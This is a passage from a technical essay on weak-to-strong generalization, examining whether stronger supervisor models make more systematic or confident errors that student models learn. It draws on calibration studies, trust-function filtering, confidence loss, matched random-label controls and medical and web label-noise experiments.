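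The experiment also leaves out the weakest supervisors, which matter most for the hypothesis. Goel and colleagues initially included three more weak models, among them Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, but dropped them because training on their labels made the students worse on some tasks. These supervisors were less accurate than the students were before training. The students' decline doesn't show that the supervisors' errors were systematic, because a student may also have too little data to average out random errors. But without these models, the published correlation cannot show whether the weakest supervisors' errors are the easiest to correct.

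## Measuring how confident supervisors are when they are wrong

Two supervisors that make the same errors can affect a student differently, because soft labels also carry each supervisor's confidence. According to the hypothesis, stronger supervisors make their remaining errors more confidently. One can test this by comparing the probabilities that supervisors of different sizes gave to their wrong answers. But those probabilities usually rise with accuracy, so the test has to check whether they rise more than the supervisors' accuracy would predict.

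### Why a confident error does more damage

Suppose a student gives each answer to a yes/no question a probability of 0.5. A soft label pulls the student toward it in proportion to the gap between the label's probability and the student's. A label that gives the wrong answer 0.55 pulls with a strength of 0.05, and one that gives it 0.95 pulls with a strength of 0.45, nine times as much. A label that gives the correct answer 0.60 pulls the other way with a strength of 0.10, enough to cancel two errors at 0.55. Canceling one error at 0.95 takes four or five such labels.

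This changes the condition under which averaging works. With hard labels, the right answer has to be the most common label for each kind of input. With soft labels, its average probability has to be above one half, and the two conditions can disagree:

- A supervisor is right on only 40% of sarcastic reviews, but it gives the right answer 0.80 when it is right and its errors only 0.55. The right answer's average probability is 0.59 (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.45), so a student with enough labels learns it.
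- Another supervisor is right on 60% of them, at 0.60, and wrong on the rest at 0.95. The average is 0.38 (0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.05), so the student learns the wrong answer, although most of the labels were correct.

None of this applies to the hard labels that Burns and colleagues used for chess.

### What to measure at each size

Three measurements are useful, using the same kind of held-out items as the error-prediction test:

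1. **A calibration curve.** Group the labels by confidence and plot the share that are right in each group.
2. **The distribution of confidence on wrong items.** A histogram is better than an average alone, because a few very confident errors can matter more than many hesitant ones.
3. **The share of all labels that are wrong at a confidence of 0.90 or more.** These errors pull hardest on the student.

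The last two need a baseline. If a supervisor is calibrated, a label with confidence *c* is wrong with probability 1 − *c*, so the supervisor's own probabilities determine how confident its errors should be:

expected confidence on errors = sum of *c*(1 − *c*) / sum of (1 − *c*)

Both sums run over all labelled items. The expected share of confident errors is the sum of (1 − *c*) over the labels with *c* ≥ 0.90, divided by the total number of labels. The table shows this calculation for four invented supervisors.

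| Supervisor | Accuracy | Average confidence on errors | Expected if calibrated | Labels wrong at 0.90 or more | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence always 0.60, calibrated | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| Confidence 0.95 on half the items and 0.65 on the rest, calibrated | 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Confidence always 0.98, calibrated | 98% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2% | 2% |
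| Confidence 0.95 on half the items but right on only 85% of them, 0.65 on the rest | 75% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

In the first three rows, confidence on errors rises from 0.60 to 0.98 without any miscalibration. The 98% accurate supervisor is the best of the three to learn from, but a plot of confidence on errors alone would seem to confirm the hypothesis. Only the last supervisor is more confident in its errors than its probabilities imply. The test should therefore measure whether the gap between observed and expected confidence on errors grows with supervisor size.

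Wrong answer keys distort this test too. Suppose 5% of the answer keys in a yes/no dataset are wrong. A supervisor that is always 99% confident, and right 99% of the time, will appear to be wrong on 5.9% of items instead of 1%. One that is always 60% confident, and right 60% of the time, will appear to be wrong on 41% instead of 40%. Faulty keys can therefore make strong supervisors look badly overconfident while hardly changing the results for weak ones.

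Training time can also change a supervisor's confidence without changing its answers. If longer fine-tuning triples the logits, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.96. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen to make the probabilities fit a set of true labels. Training one student on the original probabilities and another on the rescaled ones would show how much of the damage comes from the supervisor's confidence and how much from which items it gets wrong.

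### Calibration can hide a pattern

Suppose a supervisor gives every label a confidence of 0.80. It is right on about 97% of short reviews, which make up three quarters of the data, and on 30% of long ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But on long reviews it gives the right answer an average probability of only 0.38 (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20), and a student that treats long reviews separately will learn to get them wrong.

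This can't happen if the supervisor is calibrated within each kind of input. If it labels long reviews with confidence *c* and gets a share *c* of them right, the right answer's average probability is *c*² + (1 − *c*)², which is never below one half. Separate calibration curves are therefore worth drawing for any feature that the error-prediction test identifies. If the overall curve is accurate but the separate curves are not, the supervisor has errors that a student can learn.

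### What happens to confidence as models grow

The idea that larger models are wrong more confidently comes partly from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, they tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams and science questions. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant covers refusals and output that doesn't answer the question. As models got larger, a greater share of the responses that were not correct were incorrect rather than avoidant. Models trained to follow instructions avoided questions much less than raw models and gave more plausible wrong answers, and people checking those answers often accepted them.

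However, this is a change in how often models answer, not in the probabilities they give. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that could not count as an answer, rather than caution. A supervisor in the standard experiment has to give a probability for each class, so it cannot avoid the question. The finding matters more for supervisors that write out their labels, because a researcher would probably discard an unusable response but would keep a plausible wrong one.

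Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured calibration directly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, a general knowledge test. They tested the base models, the instruction-tuned versions with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence groups, in percentage points.

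| Family and sizes | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 6.6 → 5.7 | 11.8 → 8.0 | 16.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B → 30B | 4.3 → 4.0 | 24.0 → 11.3 | 24.2 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | 6.2 → 10.3 | 38.4 → 22.3 | 42.1 → 24.5 |

Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger one was better calibrated in all six comparisons, the opposite of what one would expect if models became overconfident as they grew. The base models show no consistent trend, though the larger Gemma 3 base model was worse calibrated, as the hypothesis predicts. Two sizes per family are limited evidence of a trend. The measure also includes the probabilities of all four answer options and doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it is only indirect evidence of how confident the models are when they are wrong.

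The type of training affected calibration error more than model size did. In a series of supervisors running from the small Qwen3 base model to the large Qwen3 chat model, calibration error would rise from 4.3 to 13.7 points, even though larger models had lower error within each type of training.

Measured confidence also depends on how the researcher obtains it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models whether a given answer was true and measured the probability they assigned to "true". That probability was 16 points higher on average when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Reading the probabilities from the supervisor's classification layer avoids this problem.

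In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models across a wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the fraction of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not, nor were base models that reasoned in writing before answering.

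They also propose an explanation. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, it could lower its cross-entropy loss by being less confident on those questions. Pretraining should remove any such miscalibration that is easy for the model to detect.

Burns and colleagues made their supervisors by fine-tuning base models on true labels, so the same pressure probably applied to those supervisors. The main exception would be a supervisor that trained for so long on so few examples that it memorised them. Its loss on those examples would be low, but it could be badly overconfident on new ones. This explanation gives no reason to expect larger supervisors to be less calibrated than smaller ones, unless they memorise more.

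The broader literature adds little on this point. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller models are worse calibrated, but it compares models such as Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4, which differ in far more than size.

### Keeping only the most confident labels

Burns and colleagues described their weak labels as typically well calibrated, so their supervisors' errors were probably about as confident as good calibration implies. But because they said only "typically", calibration could still have improved or worsened as the supervisors grew larger.

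They also tried training students on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The pattern was the same on the language datasets and in chess.

One reading that fits the hypothesis well is that a weak supervisor has low confidence in its errors, so a confidence filter removes them, while a stronger supervisor's errors are confident and pass through. But the filter could stop helping even if it still separated right labels from wrong ones. In the arithmetic example, the calibrated supervisor with 80% accuracy is right on 95% of its more confident half, so filtering would remove most of its errors. The student would still lose at least 80% of its training data, and there would be fewer errors to remove than with a weaker supervisor.

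The filter also tends to keep easy items, which hurts training even when every label is right. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models with true labels and varied the maximum difficulty of the items, keeping the number of items constant. Including harder items generally improved accuracy, although small models got worse when the items were too hard for them. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles did no better on hard ones than they had before fine-tuning.

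To tell these explanations apart, one could train three students on equal numbers of items: the items the supervisor labeled most confidently, with its weak labels; the same items with true labels; and a random selection with weak labels. Comparing the first two students would show how much harm the confident errors do. Comparing the second and third would show the combined effect of correcting the labels and choosing different items. A fourth student, trained on the random selection with true labels, would separate these two effects.

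### Predicting which labels to trust

A supervisor's internal representations may contain more information about whether a label is right than its output probability does. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the probability that a label is correct from the supervisor's last-layer representation of the final token it generated. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's labels on a new dataset without true labels. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

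Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared this with choosing labels by the supervisor's own probability and with choosing them roughly at random. Every method kept the same number of labels. The table gives the accuracy of some of their students.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Random choice | Supervisor's probability | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
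| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Maths | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Maths | Qwen3 4B → 8B | 27.2% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Maths | Qwen3 8B → 8B | 26.8% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 28.4% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The trust function beat the supervisor's own probability in every row, and the probability was often no better than a random choice. Asking the supervisor to state its confidence in words worked slightly worse than random choice in all four maths pairings tested. Some errors therefore look like correct answers in the output but can be recognised from the supervisor's internal state, so they follow a pattern that the supervisor's confidence doesn't reveal.

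The maths rows come closest to a supervisor series because the student stays the same while the supervisor grows. If stronger supervisors made more confident errors, choosing labels by probability should work less well as the supervisor grows, and the trust function's lead over that method should widen. The lead was 1.0 points with the 1.7B supervisor, 1.2 with the 4B one and 0.1 with the 8B one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the advantage is largest for weaker supervisors, possibly because their probabilities are less well calibrated on long chains of reasoning. These differences are too small to establish a trend, but they don't support the hypothesis.

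They also measured how well the trust function separates right labels from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right label ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores for the three maths supervisors were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.81. The larger supervisors' errors were no easier to recognise from the supervisors' own representations, but a student would have to use its own, which may differ.

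Some of the other scores are probably inflated. On general knowledge, the trust function for the 0.6B supervisor scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions, but only 0.85 and 0.76 on the other two datasets. It was trained on the training set of MMLU, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so it had probably seen many of the test questions and their answers. When the trust function trained on chess was applied to multiple-choice questions, its score fell to 0.56, barely above chance. The method is therefore less useful where nobody has true labels for a similar task.

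In chess, most of the student's lead over ordinary training with true labels came from the trust function's choice of puzzles, so the lead is not clear evidence that filtering worked by removing errors. The trust function favored easier puzzles, and about 5% of the moves it kept were wrong according to the answer key. Replacing these with the key's moves slightly lowered the 14B student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the supposedly wrong moves as better than the official solution.

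A 14B student trained on a random, unfiltered selection of the 0.6B supervisor's chess labels solved 38.1% of the test puzzles, close to the 39.9% it reached with true labels. This was the more surprising result, because the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles and most of its labels were presumably wrong. The student evidently didn't copy most of the errors. But much of its improvement may have come from picking up the answer format, which it could learn even from wrong moves. All the models had scored zero before any chess fine-tuning, partly because they often failed to write a valid move.

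## Comparing a student trained on real supervisor errors with one trained on random errors

Errors that repeat, depend on the input, are shared by several supervisors or come with high confidence matter only if they make the student worse. To measure that damage directly, one can train two students for each supervisor size, one on the supervisor's labels and the other on rate-matched random labels, which are the true labels with enough flipped at random to give the same error rate. Both students see equally many wrong labels, so any difference in their accuracy must come from which labels are wrong. This section calls that difference the harm from error structure.

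If errors become more systematic as supervisors grow stronger, the pattern in those errors should prevent a growing share of the student's possible improvement. The table gives an invented example.

| Supervisor | Student, real labels | Student, random labels | Possible gain | Cost of structure | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 80% | 85% | 25 points | 5 points | 20% |
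| 80% accurate | 83% | 90% | 10 points | 7 points | 70% |

The gap in points between the two students hardly changes as the supervisor grows stronger. But a stronger supervisor leaves its student less room to improve, so the gap is better measured as a share of that room. In this example the share rises, so the hypothesis that errors become more systematic would be right.

Errors in the answer key distort this comparison less than they distort the tests of shared errors. In an earlier example, a key with 5% wrong answers made two strong supervisors with unrelated errors appear to share many of them. With enough data, a student trained on either supervisor's labels and a student trained on randomly flipped labels would both score about 95% against that key. The measured loss in accuracy from systematic rather than random errors would be close to zero, which is correct.

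### Making the control fair

The test fails when the student trained on random errors can't learn either. If a supervisor is right 52% of the time and the student gets 17 labels for each kind of input, the averaging calculation predicts that the majority label would be right only about 57% of the time with random errors. Even if the real errors followed a perfect rule and the student copied all of them, it would be right 52% of the time, only 5 points lower, and a change of random seed might produce a difference of that size. The errors of the weakest supervisor in a series could therefore seem harmless only because the student had too little data. Reaching 98% with random errors would take about 2,600 labels for each kind of input.

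A very accurate supervisor causes a similar problem, since a student of a 98% accurate supervisor can gain at most 2 percentage points. The share of gain lost is worth reporting only at sizes where the student trained on random errors is clearly more accurate than its labels.

Random errors may need to match the real supervisor's error rate in each class as well as overall. Suppose a supervisor labels every true "yes" item correctly but also labels 60% of the true "no" items "yes". If the two classes are equally common, its error rate is 30%. A student can average out random flips of 30% in both classes. With this supervisor, though, most "no" items are labeled "yes", so a student with plenty of data will answer "yes" to everything. If the control used uniform flips, the measured harm from structured errors would include the harm from this bias toward "yes", which has nothing to do with any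 finer pattern in the input.

The random errors also need to match the real errors in confidence. Randomly flipped hard labels influence the student more than the supervisor's low-confidence soft labels do, so without this matching the real errors would look harmless by comparison.

A simple control is to shuffle the supervisor's soft labels among items with the same true label. This preserves accuracy, per-class error rates and confidence values, but the errors no longer depend on the item. A second control could shuffle labels only among equally difficult items. Comparing the two would show how much of the harm to the student comes from errors being concentrated on hard items.

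All of these controls need a true label for every training item, so they only work on tasks with known answers. When true labels are scarce, researchers can still find out which supervisor trains the best student. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, the number of true labels this takes depends on the number of supervisors and the geometry of their outputs, but not on the size of the student's representation.

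### Artificial errors with equal error rates

Burns and colleagues ran the comparison with the linear supervisors described earlier, which used increasingly large subsets of the numbers available to the student. They trained these supervisors on 10,000 questions and had them give hard labels to another 13,000. A supervisor with more numbers could reproduce any supervisor with fewer, so capacity grew with the size of the subset.

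The systematic pattern in real supervisors' errors kept the student from making most of its possible gain. The student agreed with its supervisors much more often than they were right. When the labels contained both systematic errors and random flips, the student corrected only the random flips.

If weakness alone made supervisors err at random, students of the weakest supervisors should have improved a great deal. Burns and colleagues do not report that they did. But ordinary supervisors are probably harder to imitate.

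For ordinary language datasets, Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a particular weak model. In each set, they put the errors in a different place:

- on the items that the weak model got wrong
- on random items
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the items where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on the items that this strong model got right with the most confidence

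PGR varied widely between these sets. The researchers also tracked agreement between the student and the labels during training on three datasets. With the weak model's errors, the student often generalised well at first and then began to learn the errors. The student learned the errors much faster when they fell on the longest prompts. With random flips, generalisation often improved throughout training.

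Real errors were thus harder to learn than a rule about length but easier than noise. If larger supervisors make more systematic errors, a student of fixed size should start copying them earlier in training, so the time when copying starts could also be a useful measure.

Because each set of labels matched the accuracy of a particular weak model, the same experiment could show whether structured errors do more additional harm to the student, compared with random ones, as supervisor size increases. Burns and colleagues discuss only how the results depend on the type of error. The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to repeat the comparison between real and random errors at every supervisor size and report the difference.

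### Following the errors into the student

Comparing accuracy shows how much damage the real errors do, but not whether the student copied them. For that, one has to look at the items that the supervisor gets wrong. On a yes/no task, three percentages are enough to work out the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats:

share repeated = (1 + agreement − supervisor accuracy − student accuracy) / (2 × supervisor error rate)

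If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 76% accurate, and they agree on 84% of items, then both are wrong on 19%. The supervisor is wrong on 30%, so the student repeats about 63% of its errors.

The student would have made some of these errors anyway, and the student trained on random errors shows how many. If that student gets 20% of the same items wrong, the real labels account for only about 43 of the 63 percentage points.

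Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on test items in every task. After ordinary training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. A student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must be repeating some of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. Early stopping did not cause this, and the trend also appeared when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Researchers who train one model to reproduce another's outputs have reported a similar difficulty, even when the student has enough capacity.

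The trend with supervisor size matters more for the hypothesis, but the paper's text does not state it. According to the caption of the agreement plots, one of which covers only the items that supervisors got wrong, agreement decreases as the gap between student and supervisor grows. For a fixed student, a larger supervisor means a smaller gap, so the caption implies that students repeat a larger share of a larger supervisor's errors, as the hypothesis predicts.

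But agreement could also rise because larger supervisors mostly fail on hard items, which the student would get wrong whatever labels it was trained on. Suppose a student trained on true labels misses 10% of the items that a small supervisor gets wrong and 40% of those that a large supervisor gets wrong. Agreement on errors would then be 30 percentage points higher for the large supervisor, even if neither supervisor's labels taught the student any errors. The published agreement results can't separate these explanations, but plotting the same agreement for students trained on random errors would.

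#### Learning the errors during training

The changes in accuracy during training are evidence in the other direction. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference data typically kept rising throughout training. The early decline described in the first section appeared when the student was much larger than its supervisor, which for a given student means the supervisor was small.

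The largest students eventually learned errors from much smaller supervisors, whereas students trained on random flips often kept improving. This suggests that small supervisors' errors were not like noise. The result is consistent with the largest students' low agreement with those errors, because a student can far outperform a weak supervisor, lose some of that lead by copying errors, and still copy fewer than a smaller student would. A student close to its supervisor's size has a smaller lead, so it can lose less.

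On the preference data, stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, so those labels were a poor basis for choosing when to stop.

#### Protecting the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues also changed the loss so that the student could hold on to answers that contradict its labels. EleutherAI gives a simple form of this confidence loss, in which the student trains toward a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

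target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. EleutherAI set α to 0.5 and used the median of the student's last 32 predictions as the threshold.

If a label gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the target for the right answer in ordinary training is 0.1. If the student already favours the right answer, the confidence loss raises that target to 0.55 (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), so training no longer pushes the student to switch answers. The loss also preserves the student's mistakes. If the label gives the right answer 0.9 but the student favours the wrong one, the target for the right answer is only 0.45. The method should therefore help when the student's early answers are better than the labels and hurt when they are worse.

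The results of Burns and colleagues fit this. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. Agreement between student and supervisor fell, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it trained on. The benefit of stopping training at the best moment also shrank, from 15 points to about 5 for large gaps between supervisor and student.

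The confidence loss helped most with the smallest supervisor, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. If that supervisor's errors had averaged out by themselves, the loss would have had little left to fix. The large student evidently knew enough to reject many of these errors but learned them anyway in ordinary training.

EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. It did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold in either of two tests (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). EleutherAI estimates that these models correspond to a range of sizes where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so the results don't conflict.

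### When the student can read the supervisor's answer

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the weak labels unchanged but made them trivial to predict. They added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, in wording such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match the weak labels by repeating that opinion.

| Average PGR | Ordinary training | With confidence loss |
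|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Prompts that state the weak label | 0.002 | 0.046 |

Almost all of the improvement disappeared, although the supervisor made the same errors and only the student's ability to predict them had changed. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its effect varied so much that the average is uncertain (0.046 ± 0.108).

The experiment is an extreme version of a problem that Burns and colleagues expect with future models. Their students were not pretrained to predict what small language models would say. A future model trained on large amounts of human text will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. It could then learn to give a human labeller's answer instead of its own best answer. Real errors could therefore harm a student much more than random ones when the supervisor is human,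 even if the difference is smaller for every small model in a series and doesn't change with size within the series.

### Real and random errors in medical images

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared real and random errors in medical image labels. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical figures and their captions, to label the images without any training on the task. They then trained small image classifiers on a mixture of these weak labels and a limited number of expert labels. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

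They propose that the student's error has two parts that training can reduce:

error = α / (*g* + λ*w*)^β + δ / (1 + γ*g*)^ρ + ε

Here *g* is the number of expert labels and *w* the number of weak ones. The first term is error from limited data. Both kinds of label reduce it, and one weak label reduces it as much as λ expert labels do. The second term comes from the labelling model's systematic errors, and only expert labels reduce it. The last term, ε, is error that more data can't remove. If the weak labels' errors are purely random flips, the second term is zero, so adding weak labels always helps.

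For balanced yes/no labels with independent flips, the theory predicts that λ is 1 minus the entropy of the flip probability in bits. At a flip probability of 27.2%, λ is about 0.16, so 50,000 such labels should be worth about 7,800 expert ones. As the flip probability approaches 50%, λ shrinks in proportion to the same squared factor as in the averaging calculation.

The clearest test used PCAM, a set of lymph node image patches, half of which contain metastatic cancer. BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of the patches. The table gives the AUC of students trained only on expert labels, and of students also trained on 50,000 labels containing either BiomedCLIP's errors or random flips at the same rate.

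| Expert labels | Expert labels only | Plus BiomedCLIP's labels | Plus randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.848 | 0.938 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |

In every row, the structure of BiomedCLIP's errors lowered the student's AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 compared with random errors. Adding the randomly flipped labels to ten expert labels gave a better student than 1,000 expert labels alone, while adding BiomedCLIP's labels to the same ten gave a worse student than 100 expert labels alone. With 1,000 expert labels, adding the randomly flipped labels still improved the student, while adding BiomedCLIP's made it worse, as the two-term law predicts.

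The exact form of the law has less support. On the other two datasets, the law fitted the results better than a version without the systematic term, but extra parameters always improve a fit to the same data. Two of the fits also gave λ values of 1.46 and 3.84, which would make a weak label more valuable than an expert one.

The comparison between real and random errors came out differently across the three datasets.

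| Dataset | What students had to learn | What BiomedCLIP answered | Error rate used for random flips | AUC with real errors minus AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM | Cancer or no cancer | The same question | 27.2% | −0.09 to −0.11 |
| ISIC 2019 | Eight types of skin lesion | Malignant or benign | 20.5% | −0.08 to −0.20 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Fifteen labels, several of which can apply at once | Abnormal or normal | 28.3% | +0.03 to +0.04 |

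On ISIC, part of the drop in the student's performance comes from the question asked. The answer "malignant" doesn't specify which of several cancers an image shows, whereas diagnosis labels with random flips are still right about 80% of the time.

On the chest X-rays, real errors did less damage than random flips because most of the findings are rare. If 2% of 10,000 X-rays show a finding, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 143 of the 200 true positives and adds about 2,770 false ones, so only about 5% of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP's rating of an X-ray as abnormal is a crude signal, but nearly every disease is more common in X-rays rated abnormal. With 100 expert labels, the AUC for consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung) was 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random flips.

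The same crude abnormality score was harmful as a label for "no finding", which applies to more than half of the X-rays. Because the students were trained on it for every category, they learned to rank healthy patients below sick ones on this label. Their AUC on it was 0.284, far below chance.

The X-ray result is not strong evidence that structured errors can be better than random ones. BiomedCLIP's 28.3% error rate was for classifying X-rays as normal or abnormal, but Xu and colleagues flipped the labels for each finding at that rate, so the two students' training labels didn't have matching error rates on individual findings. Shuffling BiomedCLIP's labels separately among X-rays with and without each finding would have matched the error rates, and might have reversed the result.

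PCAM is free of this problem, but it is weak evidence about weak-to-strong generalization. BiomedCLIP has about 400 million parameters, while the students had 8 to 89 million and had mostly been pretrained on everyday photographs. Six student architectures reached about the same limit with BiomedCLIP's labels, between 0.841 and 0.865. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students did copy fewer errors, perhaps because their pretraining had taught them more about the task. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare real and random errors across a series of labelling models, so their results show that structure in the errors can do a lot of harm, but not whether the harm grows with the supervisor's strength.

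### Mislabelled images from the web

An earlier comparison seems to contradict the PCAM result. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared random label flips with the wrong labels found in image search results. They collected images from Google by searching for class names and for similar pictures, and had three to five people check each image against its label. They then built training sets with 0% to 80% wrong labels for 100 classes of everyday images (Mini-ImageNet) and 196 models of car (Stanford Cars).

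The table gives the best accuracy that an ordinary network reached during training, averaged over the ten noise levels.

| Dataset and training | Random flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Web errors did much less damage than random flips in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the difference was within the margin of error. The network's pretraining in that case had included the same classes with correct labels, which may have protected it from both kinds of error.

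Jiang and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that mislabelled web images still look like the class they are filed under or are related to it. How they inserted the errors probably matters too. They made random errors by changing an image's label, and web errors by keeping the label and replacing the image with a wrong search result, which often belonged to none of the dataset's classes. If a search for "ladybird" returns a red umbrella with black spots, a network may learn to call such umbrellas ladybirds, which would not lower its accuracy on a test set without umbrellas.

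A weak supervisor, by contrast, mislabels the same kind of items that the student will be tested on, so a student that learns the pattern of errors will repeat it in the test. The web results show that structured errors hurt only when their pattern also appears in the test items, not that a supervisor's systematic errors are harmless.

The length of training affects this comparison too. With random flips, the networks' accuracy fell well below its peak as training went on, because they memorised individual wrong labels. With web errors the fall was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero at some noise levels. A matched-control test that trains its students for many passes over the data could therefore overstate the harm from random errors. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training for only a few passes. Reporting both the best and the final accuracy would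 show whether memorisation affects the result.

*NoisywikiHow* (2023) repeated the comparison with text. The task was to identify what a person is trying to do from one step of a how-to guide, with 158 possible answers. To imitate human mistakes, the researchers replaced the most easily confused steps with similar steps from other categories and kept the original labels. BART, a pretrained language model, generalised much better with these errors than with random flips at the same rate. But this design also changes the input instead of the label, so it has the same limitation as the web images.

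Although the realistic errors did less damage, they were harder to remove. Several standard methods for finding wrong labels assume that the model has a high loss on them. In *NoisywikiHow*, that was true of random flips, but the losses on right and wrong labels overlapped closely when the errors were realistic. Co-teaching, one such method, has two networks choose low-loss examples for each other. It helped with random flips but mostly did worse than ordinary training when the errors were realistic.

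Co-teaching helped more in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where students also had expert labels. On the skin images, with 1,000 expert labels and 5,000 from BiomedCLIP, it raised AUC from 0.624 to 0.755, but a student trained on the expert labels alone reached 0.854.
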